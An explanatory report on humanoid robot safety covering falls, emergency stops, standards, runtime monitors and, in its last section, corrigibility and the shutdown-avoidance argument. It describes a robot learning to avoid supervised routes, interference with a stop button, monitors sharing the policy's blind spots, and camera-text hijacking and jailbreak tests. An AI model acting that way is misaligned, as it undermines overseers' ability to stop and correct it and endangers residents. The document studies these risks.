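$$E = mg\,\Delta h = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.7 \approx 410 \text{ J}$$

A 20 kg sack falling from a shelf 2.1 m high releases about as much energy. In the same model, a head 1.6 m above the ankles lands at about 6.6 metres per second, or 24 km/h.

Unlike the pendulum, a real robot has knees that tend to buckle without power, so it may slump instead of toppling full length. Friction in the gears also slows the fall. If the joints lock, the feet can hold a small lean that free ankles could not, and the robot may not fall at all. The energy figure is an upper limit on what a person could absorb, because the floor and the robot's body absorb some of it. The injury also depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the person. A fall onto a toddler would still be unacceptable.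 Prather and Keller warn that a failed humanoid may tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath, including pets, small children and elderly people.

### Getting down before the power goes

The most direct remedy is for the robot to kneel or sit before its power is cut. If it kneels until its centre of mass is 0.5 m above the floor, a fall releases about 180 joules instead of 410. If it sits stably, it may not fall, and the motors can safely lose power.

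However, the robot needs power, a working balance controller and clear floor space to kneel. It may also have to finish its step first. It has nowhere to kneel halfway up a staircase. If the balance controller has failed, a command to kneel may make the robot fall.

A robot that can't avoid falling may still be able to influence where it lands. In 2009 Seung-kook Yun, Ambarish Goswami and Yoshiaki Sakagami proposed a method for turning a falling humanoid away from a person. The robot takes a quick step, which changes which edge of its foot it tips over, and then swings its limbs and trunk to turn further. A controller running at 50 Hz can send about 37 commands in the 0.75 seconds of the pendulum example, so it has time to do this. But the robot also has to detect where everyone is, and in a crowded room there may be no clear direction to fall in. The method can't be used after a category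 0 stop, which cuts the power the robot needs to step.

### Wheels, weight and speed

A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem. Suppose the base extends 0.3 m in front of the centre of mass, which is 0.7 m high. On a level floor, the robot won't tip over until it leans more than about 23°, with or without power. It can also brake at up to about 4 m/s² without pitching forward, so it can stop from 1 m/s in roughly 12 cm. However, it can't climb stairs or cross high thresholds. Many care homes have lifts and level floors and would rarely need a robot with legs, but a family in a narrow three-storey house might. The arms may still sag or drop what they're holding when the power goes off.

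Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from a collision, but not from a fall. A 60 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 30 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.5 metres per second, the maximum speed that China's new standards recommend near people, it carries 7.5 joules. Both figures are small compared with the 410 joules released when it falls. To reduce that energy, a designer has to make the robot lighter or shorter. NEO, at 30 kg, would release half as much energy over the same drop. Sprout weighs 22.7 kg and is much shorter, so it would release about 100 joules, assuming its centre of mass dropped 0.45 m.

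Force limits also don't protect a person once a robot has fallen on them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work near people, limits the force of a robot pressing on a person's chest to 140 newtons. A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 newtons, so it exceeds that limit with only a quarter of its weight on the person. Prather and Keller point out that collaborative robots rely on force limits when they can't avoid contact, but a humanoid can also tip over onto someone it wasn't touching. They add that current standards for collaborative robots don't cover helping an elderly person out of bed, which many people hope humanoids will do.

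### A controller that the policy cannot overrule

Something has to trigger these measures, and the learned policy is a poor choice because it may be what has gone wrong. Makers therefore fit a separate safety controller, a small industrial computer with a short, fixed program. It reads the stop buttons and safety sensors and can trigger a stop whatever the policy is doing.

Digit's controller provides functions that meet "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines these levels, requires level d safety functions to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day run for 7.3 million hours a year, so the fleet could average up to seven such failures a year. A failure can hurt someone only if the stop is needed before anyone discovers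 the fault.

That is a demanding level of reliability, far above any human supervisor's. But it applies only to the path from a signal to a stop. If no sensor detects the person behind the pallet, the controller receives no signal to stop the robot.

### How much room an automatic stop needs

Industrial robots that share a floor with workers can use a *protective separation distance*. If a person comes closer than this, the robot must start to stop. With constant speeds, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 is

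$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time between detection and the start of braking, $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, and $S_s$ the distance it travels while stopping. $C$ allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them, and $Z$ for errors in measuring both positions. Designers who don't measure the person's speed assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

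Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 m to stop, that $C$ and $Z$ add up to 0.3 m, and that an automatic system reacts in 0.1 seconds. The remote supervisor in the previous section's example needed 1.87 seconds, including video and connection delays.

| | Automatic stop | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the person walks | 0.96 m | 3.79 m |
| Distance the robot walks before it brakes | 0.10 m | 1.87 m |
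| Stopping distance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation needed | 1.61 m | 6.21 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the distance needed, because the person and the robot both keep walking. Few rooms in a care home would have the 6.21 m that a supervisor needs to stop the robot, but an automatic stop could work in a wide corridor.

The formula suits robots that stay where they stop. An average humanoid is 163 cm tall, so if it topples after halting, it can hit someone more than 1.5 m from its feet. A cautious designer might add the robot's height to the required distance, which doubles it to about 3.2 m. Or she might treat the robot as dangerous until it has sat down. If sitting takes two seconds, the required distance becomes 4 m, since the person could keep walking towards the robot meanwhile. The time a robot takes to sit therefore matters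 almost as much as how quickly it detects someone.

Keeping people at a distance also can't work for every job. To hand over the tea, the robot has to come within arm's length of the armchair, so the designer has to rely instead on low speed, low force and a body that is very unlikely to tip.

### What Digit does when someone approaches

Agility unveiled its fifth-generation robot, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. The company built it to work without the physical barriers that earlier Digits needed, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's chief business officer said that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure.

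Agility's robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people. When someone comes near, it moves around them, stops or sits down, and uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers the response if the person is dangerously close. In the promotional video that Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, a person comes round a corner and the robot drops to its knees. Agility's chief technology officer has said that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

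Sitting down is a sensible way to avoid a dangerous fall, particularly as Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and would release nearly 890 joules over the same 0.7 m drop as in the earlier example. But the video shows only that the robot can kneel in time when the company stages the encounter. The same report in Claims Journal still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

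Even with a separate safety controller, the whole chain also still depends on AI, because learned software helps to detect the person. Suppose a robot meets 200 people in a shift and fails to recognise one in a thousand (both figures are invented). It would miss someone every five shifts on average, however reliable the controller was. Agility Robotics acknowledges the issue and argues that makers should measure how often such detection fails and why, and keep checking it after the robots are in use, since conditions change and models can get worse.

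There is less independent evidence on Digit than its publicity suggests. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* repeats Agility's claim that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against American workplace safety standards, on a customer's production line. If accurate, that is a real achievement, but it applies to the older model, which works behind barriers. Digit 5 is due to carry a CE mark, which a machine needs for sale in the European Union. Early access is planned for the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year.

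The robot's person detection runs on a safety computer from the chip company NVIDIA, and Agility is joining an inspection programme that NVIDIA runs for such systems. NVIDIA says several certification bodies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the programme's laboratory as part of their own process. Joining the programme does not certify the robot, and none of these steps yet independently proves that Digit 5 is safe beside people.

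### Who could have reached the stop?

Many humanoids already work among the public with far less protection than a warehouse provides. In early 2026, one was dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when it moved too close to some diners and slapped their table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. One employee couldn't pull it away, and it took two more to restrain it. Its legs kept marching while they held it. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze mid-move.

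Accounts of the cause differ. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). In a statement, Haidilao blamed the lack of space and said that the robot had moved closer to the table at a guest's request (Fox Business, *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*). On either account, the software may have been following its commands correctly, with no fault to detect, so a person had to stop the robot.

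The diners had no obvious way to stop the robot. The employee behind it was in the best position to do so, but Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes how she had to hold on to it with one arm while she apparently searched for the controls in a phone app. She and her colleagues were also ducking its arms. An app is a bad emergency stop because the phone may be locked or in another room, and only someone who knows the app can use it.

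Jacobs quotes an online commenter who asked why the robot had no big red button on its back. In this case the employee could probably have reached one. The only damage was some spilled sauce, but a button that simply cut the power could have made the robot go limp in the arms of three people, next to a hot pot table where diners cook in boiling broth. The staff needed a button that anyone could press and that triggered a controlled stop.

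An operator can lose hold of a remote control. In September 2026, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters. He dodged a second kick and wasn't hurt. A better remote would let the robot keep moving only while it receives a signal and the operator grips the handset. Dropping the handset would then trigger a controlled stop. In a home with unreliable Wi-Fi, a similar rule could make the robot stop and kneel several times a day.

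Small children can't be expected to use any of these devices. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers thought the robot was working as intended. If it was, a better fault detector wouldn't have helped the child, but keeping the child far enough away or stopping the robot automatically might have.

Even a stationary robot can cause trouble. In Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone turned round to find a humanoid behind her. She went to hospital as a precaution, though she was not physically injured. The robot was running on programmed instructions with remote supervision, and its operator was nearby. The man in charge of it said it had been waiting for her to move on, according to The Indian Express' *'Tech needs manners'* (2026). If his account is right, a stop button would have made no difference, because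 the robot had already stopped. It needed a way to make its presence known from a few metres away.

These incidents come from news reports and viral videos, which favour spectacular failures, so they can't show how often humanoids go wrong. They do show that the person nearest the robot often doesn't have the controls.

### Standards that arrive after the robots

No published international safety standard yet deals specifically with robots that must balance. One is in preparation, ISO 25785-1, but it is still a committee draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She expects publication around May 2028, which she says is fast for a standard. Agility plans to have Digit 5 on general sale before then, by the end of 2027,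 so early buyers will have to judge its safety partly by rules for other kinds of machine.

ISO's draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, also covers only industrial environments. It defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so the restaurant in Cupertino wouldn't count. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

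Robots in restaurants and homes fall under a different standard, ISO 13482. A revised edition, now in final draft, will replace the 2014 one. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revised edition covers service robots for personal and commercial use, including the conditions under which they may touch people. Like most such standards, the standard is voluntary, though Franklin notes that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

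Prather and Keller consider stability the main bottleneck. They want ASTM, the American standards body, to lead on test methods, IEEE to lead on ways to measure performance, and ISO to lead on safety thresholds. They also want an accepted safety standard in place before humanoids work around the public or untrained people, but the industry has not waited for one.

Homes are the hardest case because there is no agreed way to test robots for them. An engineer can reproduce a warehouse aisle, including its lighting and floor, but a home contains children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects, all of which move. In Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from unexpected situations. His figure is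 a guess, and his company stands to gain if makers buy more data. Koetsier also argues that a polished demonstration gives no information about rare events, which is harder to dispute.

A long record of factory work doesn't settle the matter either. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its robots. If none of those hours included a dangerous fall, the true rate could still be as high as one fall in about 22,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a thousand home robots working four hours a day would have about 67 dangerous falls a year, even if the homes were as orderly as a warehouse.

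## Software that monitors the robot and calls for help

Nobody can watch a robot for hours and reliably catch a rare error, and a separate safety controller reacts only to the few signals its designers connected to it. Many engineers therefore propose a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the robot all day, handles some problems itself and calls a person for the rest.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it does with the tea | What it needs |
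|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | The next movement, against a physical limit | Slows the arm near a resident's face | Accurate positions and speeds |
| Failure predictor | How closely the situation resembles the moments before earlier trouble | Calls an operator when the grip on the cup looks wrong | Recordings of failures or takeovers |
| Rule checker | The planned action, against rules in words | Refuses to hand the cup to a toddler | A language model that recognises the hazard |

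### Limits on motion

To build a safety filter, a designer first writes a function $h(x)$ of the robot's situation $x$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If an arm must stay 0.3 m from a resident's face, $h$ can be the distance minus 0.3 m. The filter lets a command $u$ through only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the robot may use up its margin, but it must do so more slowly as less remains, and at the limit it must stop. Engineers call $h$ a *control barrier function*. If the policy's command $u_\pi$ breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that meets it:

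$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\,\lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the resident sits still. The arm may approach her face at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.3 m away, 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m, and 0.1 m/s at 0.4 m. If the policy commands 0.7 m/s at 0.8 m, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s and the delivery continues.

The robot can't always meet the condition. If the resident leans forward at 0.5 metres per second when the arm is 0.8 metres away, the arm has to stop. If someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second from the same distance, it has to retreat at 1.1 metres per second, which a humanoid may be unable to do without falling. The example also assumes the robot can change speed instantly, so a real designer has to account for braking time in $h$. If the camera doesn't detect the resident, the filter uses the wrong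 distance.

Filters also cover only hazards that someone can write as a formula, and nobody has a formula for whether a resident is awake enough to hold a cup.

### Knowing when to ask

A robot may need help before it moves, because an instruction can fit several actions. Allen Ren and colleagues proposed a way to handle this in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). A language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot then uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to keep every action it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and asks a person if more than one remains.

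1. Engineers collect $n$ past requests for which people have marked the right action.
2. For each request they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. They sort these scores from low to high and, for an error rate $\varepsilon$, take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. Call it $q$.
4. In use, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least $1-q$.

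With 19 past requests and an error rate of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 18th score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.25. The examples below apply this rule to two invented requests.

| Request | Blue mug | White mug | Glass | Jug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring her usual cup" | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Two remain, so the robot asks |
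| "Bring the water glass" | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.02 | One remains, so the robot acts |

If the care home wants an error rate of 5 percent, the robot uses the score at position 19, which is the highest. If that score is 0.92, the robot now keeps every action above 0.08 and asks about both requests. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 past requests. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every action and ask every time.

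In return, the robot's remaining options include the right action in at least 90 percent of requests (for $\varepsilon$ = 10 percent), however poor the language model is. A poor model makes the robot ask more questions. The 90 percent guarantee holds only if new and past requests are like random draws from the same pool. A new resident with a strong accent or a move to another building breaks that assumption. Engineers also have to recalculate the scores after they update the model.

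The 90 percent target is also an average across all requests. If a tenth of requests concern medicines, the method could keep the right action for 95 percent of the others and only 45 percent of the medicine requests and still meet its target. With only 19 past requests, the true rate could easily be several points off. Asking which cup to bring also doesn't help if the cup tilts on the way.

### Predicting a takeover

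Engineers can train software to catch trouble during a movement by using data from the moments before people stepped in. Singh, Caniot and colleagues did this in October on Miroki, a humanoid from the French company Enchanted Tools, in *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026). The robot used its right arm and a claw gripper to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups.

The starting policies came from about 55 demonstrations per task. They usually reached the right place and then failed over a small error. In eight to ten further runs per task, a person with a handheld controller added small adjustments to the policy's movements where needed. Singh and colleagues froze the policy and used these runs to train an add-on:

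$$a = a_{\text{base}} + g\,r$$

The adjustment $r$ is a residual correction, like those in the section on takeovers. The gate $g$ is new. It predicts human corrections and switches the adjustment on (1) or off (0). The researchers used the five time steps before each correction began as its positive examples. They left out the moments when the person was already adjusting the arm, since the robot won't encounter them when it works alone. A comparison gate trained on those later moments never switched on in ten autonomous runs, while the gate trained on the preceding time steps switched on in all ten.

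The corrections also showed how to move. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint adjustments accounted for at least 96 percent of the squared magnitude of people's corrections. The robot then tried adjustments in those directions by itself over two rounds, and reinforcement learning picked the ones that led to success.

| Task | Frozen policy | Copying the person's adjustments | Learning adjustments from success |
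|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Insert marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stack cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Average success rose from 33.3 to 75 percent, a large gain, although the individual figures are uncertain because each cell had only 12 attempts. Copying the person hardly helped. The timing of her corrections seems to have been more useful than her exact movements.

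The gate was much less impressive at predicting corrections. On marker insertion its AUROC was 0.853, which means that it scores a randomly chosen moment from just before a correction higher than a randomly chosen ordinary moment about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet it caught only 17 of 36 correction onsets in recordings held back from training, and with so few onsets the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 63 percent.

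Both figures can be true because the AUROC compares pairs of moments, while in use the gate has to pick out a few moments from many. Only 3.7 percent of the moments in the test came just before a correction. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged moments that were flagged correctly, averaged over all possible settings, was 0.137. That is almost four times the 0.037 that random flagging would score, but it still means roughly six in seven flagged moments were false alarms. The score for cup stacking was higher, at 0.340.

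This was good enough for the gate's job, because a needless adjustment moves a joint by a fraction of a degree and a missed one leaves the robot no worse than before. Singh and colleagues didn't build the gate to call an operator, and it would do that badly, since it was open for 8.5 percent of the time steps in marker insertion and 21.3 percent in cup stacking. They note that the gate may vary with how different people choose when to step in, and suggest replacing or supplementing it with a vision-language model that monitors continuously.

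### What rare events do to an alarm

Errors in a working robot should be much rarer than 3.7 percent of moments, which makes them harder to forecast. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, a November essay from Google DeepMind, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids in a care home in 2036 and argue that people must be able to predict what a robot will do. They write that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it makes 100 mistakes.

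Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of those mistakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of good movements. These invented figures would be excellent by the standard of the Miroki test.

| Mistakes per 10,000 movements | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 500 | 0.2% |

As the robot improves, real alarms become rarer and harder to pick out because the false ones continue. If each call takes two minutes, the calls in the first row would occupy an operator for 19.5 hours a day with a single robot, and she would soon start dismissing them unread.

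Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, which cuts false alarms but lets more mistakes through. Where to set it depends on what each kind of error costs. Calling a person is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{call}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance of trouble, $C_{\text{call}}$ the cost of a call and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm the call would prevent. If a call costs $1 and a spilled cup $20, the robot should call when the chance of a spill exceeds 5 percent, and a good predictor might manage that. If the harm is a broken hip that the home values at $1 million, it should call at one in a million. No predictor trained on a few dozen corrections can tell one in a million from one in a thousand, so for the worst accidents the home still needs limits on speed, weight and force.

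### Letting software take over

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) use additional software to deal with trouble so that the monitor can call a person less often. They trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning, in which an operator normally watches and takes over when the attempts go wrong. Their *scheduler*, a learned program, chooses what controls the arm for the next short stretch. It can leave the learning policy in charge, steer the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a conventional program for the task that locates the objects and grasps them step by step.

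The scheduler learns a value for each option from the results of earlier attempts, and picks the available option with the highest value. It loses points for calling for either form of help and for taking too long. It might still call for help every time, and then nobody would find out how good the policy has become. Lin and colleagues therefore periodically make it let the policy work unaided, and lengthen these periods as the policy succeeds.

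| Method | Average success on five tasks | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides when to step in (HIL-SERL) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| Automatic recovery from one demonstration (AutoSERL) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| Recovery learned beforehand (UniIntervene) | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

On the longest task, moving a ring, humans controlled 0.3 percent of steps, or about 24 seconds in 131 minutes. The policy's share of control on that task rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 percent.

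The policy still relied on help despite the low figure. Some form of intervention was running in 56 percent of training steps on average, and nearly all of it was automated. Without the conventional program, success on the two tasks tested fell to zero. A person had written that program for those tasks, so part of the human effort had moved from operating the robot to writing code. A person could also still take over as a safety override, mostly in the early stage, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Somebody therefore had to keep watching, and the 0.77 percent doesn't include that time.

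This work also used a single arm, bolted in place, for tasks such as plugging in a USB stick. The same approach on a humanoid would need a conventional program for every chore. Makers turned to learned policies because conventional programs can't do some of those chores.

*REVOLVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from the camera image whether a robot arm can still finish its task. If the model judges that it can't, a conventional controller takes over. Human effort over 400 runs fell from 2.67 hours to about 8 minutes. At first the model's judgements were right 72 percent of the time. People checked them, and the software stored each mistake with the correct answer and showed the model similar past cases. After four updates, accuracy had risen to 80.5 percent.

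Both systems look for tasks that are going badly, but a task can go well and still be dangerous. The scheduler in UniIntervene++ is rewarded for finishing the task but not for keeping away from people. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, a simulated test that checks each run against formal safety rules. Tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule, and a monitor that watches only for failure would have missed them.

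### Rules in words

A rule checker screens a robot's tasks for danger. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots and checked them against a "robot constitution", a list of rules partly inspired by Asimov's laws. The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, so they also ruled out harmless tasks such as handing someone a cup of tea. Google DeepMind also kept each robot in sight of a human supervisor with an off switch.

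To be useful near people, a robot must be able to judge hazards as well as obey bans. In March 2025 the laboratory introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of this ability. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes the second version, which tests whether AI models know, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be given hot coffee. It includes generated videos in which a safe scene turns unsafe, to test whether the model would step in.

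A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, followed in July 2026. It tests a model that directs a robot's movements through a separate policy, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The model should refuse unsafe actions, judge whether a task is possible and ask for human help when it is uncertain.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model, which Google DeepMind released for this role, stopped a humanoid when a person came near and had it resume once the area was clear. The model is less reliable at following what the robot is doing. It correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When locating key events, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

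Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stop near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Those settings would seem to include care homes.

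The next release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came on 10 November with a method that steers the robot around hazards while it acts. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that in Google's own tests, this raised safe task completion by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people. A 43 percent rise means little without the starting rate, since it could take a robot from 20 to 29 percent or from 60 to 86 percent.

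The same release included ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which disguises dangerous requests as harmless ones. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon checking the robot's decisions, the system resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for ER 2, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent on 1,500 requests. Nobody outside the company has verified either pair of figures. At 98.8 percent, 18 of the 1,500 requests would still get through, and someone who wants to misuse a robot can keep trying.

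Outside tests of robots in general have had worse results. Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI in physical settings, put a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Across its tests, robots crossed the accepted risk line 27 percent of the time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, which cites Metro. When the testers blurred the camera images, as a greasy lens in a kitchen might, the figure rose to 88 percent.

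Engineers can also write rules in formal logic, such as that the hob is never on while the kitchen is empty, and an ordinary program can check them without a language model. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that such guardrails only abort the task, and that they struggle when the instruction is harmless but a hazard appears during the task. If a toddler crawls behind a robot carrying tea, stopping with the hot cup above her may be the wrong response. The paper proposes a memory of skills for removing a hazard and then finishing the task.

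### Is this still human oversight?

A person who only answers calls oversees only what the monitor detects. Otherwise, her influence depends on choices someone made earlier, most importantly the threshold for calling her. Singh and colleagues set theirs with Youden's J, a standard statistic that subtracts the share of ordinary moments flagged from the share of real cases caught. When 3.7 percent of moments are real cases, this treats a miss as 26 times as bad as a false alarm (0.963 divided by 0.037). That ratio doesn't matter when a miss leaves the elbow off by a fraction of a degree, but when a miss could scald someone, choosing the ratio is a moral judgement, and a statistical default is a poor way to make it.

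Conformal prediction at least makes the trade-off between mistakes and questions explicit, because someone has to choose the acceptable error rate. If a care home can lower that rate after a bad week, it can correct the robot's behavior in advance, and staff will see the robot ask more questions as a result.

#### Shared blind spots

A monitor can catch a policy's perceptual mistakes only if it perceives the scene differently. The gate on Miroki uses the frozen policy's visual features, and the scheduler in UniIntervene++ uses a frozen copy of its policy's image-processing network. Engineers do this to save data and computing time. But if those features don't distinguish a glass table from empty space, the policy will drive a cup into the table and the monitor will detect nothing unusual.

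Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of a policy's ordinary errors but 90 percent of the errors the policy makes by misreading an image. If the policy makes equal numbers of each, the monitor misses 50 percent overall, but a test on ordinary errors alone would show a miss rate of 10 percent.

Running the monitor on a different model from the policy helps only partly, since both models may depend on the same camera. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes CHAI, an attack that hijacks robots with deceptive text placed where their cameras will see it. A monitor that reads the same text could be misled along with the policy. A different kind of sensor is a better check. For example, a force sensor in the wrist can detect that the cup's weight is gone, whatever the camera shows.

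#### Finding the misses

The operator gets no call about an error the monitor missed, so someone has to look for these errors. Random checks work poorly when serious errors are rare. If one in 1,000 deliveries without an alarm contained a serious error, a reviewer who watched 300 would probably find none. She would do better to start from broken cups and residents' complaints, and to stage faults that the monitor should catch, including some with a smeared lens.

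That work requires people who know what a good delivery looks like and have time to watch recordings. In the REVOLVE experiments, the monitor improved because people compared its judgements with their own. A care home that bought a monitor to replace these people would also lose its way of checking whether the monitor works.

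## Whether the robot's own AI accepts correction

A monitor can raise an alarm and a nurse can press stop, but neither helps much if the robot's own software works against them. Most machines, such as kettles, can't affect whether somebody turns them off. A humanoid that plans several steps ahead might be able to, because its plan can take account of the person who can press stop.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. For the robot that carries tea, they would look like this:

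- It lets people turn it off or alter it, and preferably helps them. When the nurse presses stop, it stops.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people in charge. It doesn't record a spilled cup as a delivered one.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them. If its stop button comes loose, it tells the staff.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. If it passes a job to a second robot, people can stop that one too.

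Corrigibility is different from obedience. A perfectly obedient robot would hand hot tea to a toddler if a visitor told it to, whereas a corrigible robot may refuse, as long as people can still stop it and change it. A robot that carries out every order can still fail to be corrigible, for example if its reports are so misleadingly positive that nobody ever orders it to stop.

A stop button doesn't guarantee that people can correct a robot's software. The software of the care-home robot with the red button never worked against anyone, but its maker had provided no way to change it.

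### Why a goal can count against stopping

The argument that a goal-directed system will avoid shutdown has four premises and a conclusion. It doesn't assume that the system feels fear or wants to live.

1. The system chooses the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running.
3. It can predict that people may stop it.
4. Some available action would make a stop less likely, at little cost to the goal.
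5. It will therefore take that action, unless something in its goal weighs against doing so.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Soares and colleagues extend the argument to retraining. A system that pursues one goal will give a low rating to a future in which it pursues another, even if it has worked out that its programmers intended it to have the other goal.

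The premise that a robot achieves more while running holds for almost any errand, but the other premises depend on the software. A policy that only turns camera images into arm movements probably has no representation of a stop button, so it can't plan around one. A language model that plans the robot's day and reads messages from staff might be able to. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down on command, and that the problem appears only when a system is general enough to consider interfering.

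A robot can also learn to avoid correction without any planning. Suppose engineers train a robot by giving it 10 points for each completed delivery and none for a delivery that somebody stops. In the lounge, the nurse can see the cup tilt and stops 30 percent of deliveries, so the robot earns 7 points on average. A back corridor takes longer, which loses the robot a point, but nobody stops it there, so it earns 9. Training will move the robot into the corridor, where it will keep tilting cups.

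A system trained by reward can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and only some training algorithms prevent this. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed this in 2016, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines. In the corridor example, engineers could leave stopped deliveries out of the scoring, but then the robot would learn nothing from the tilts the nurse noticed. They would do better to penalise the tilt itself, if a sensor can measure it.

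### The price of a shutdown

A designer might instead reward the robot for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such a reward can be too small or too large.

Suppose that a delivery is worth 10 points, that there is a 20 percent chance of someone pressing stop, and that the robot gets $c$ points for shutting down if they do. Some form of interference would cut the chance of a press to 5 percent, at a cost of 1 point from the delivery. The expected scores are

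$$\text{leave the button alone: } 0.8\times 10+0.2c = 8+0.2c$$

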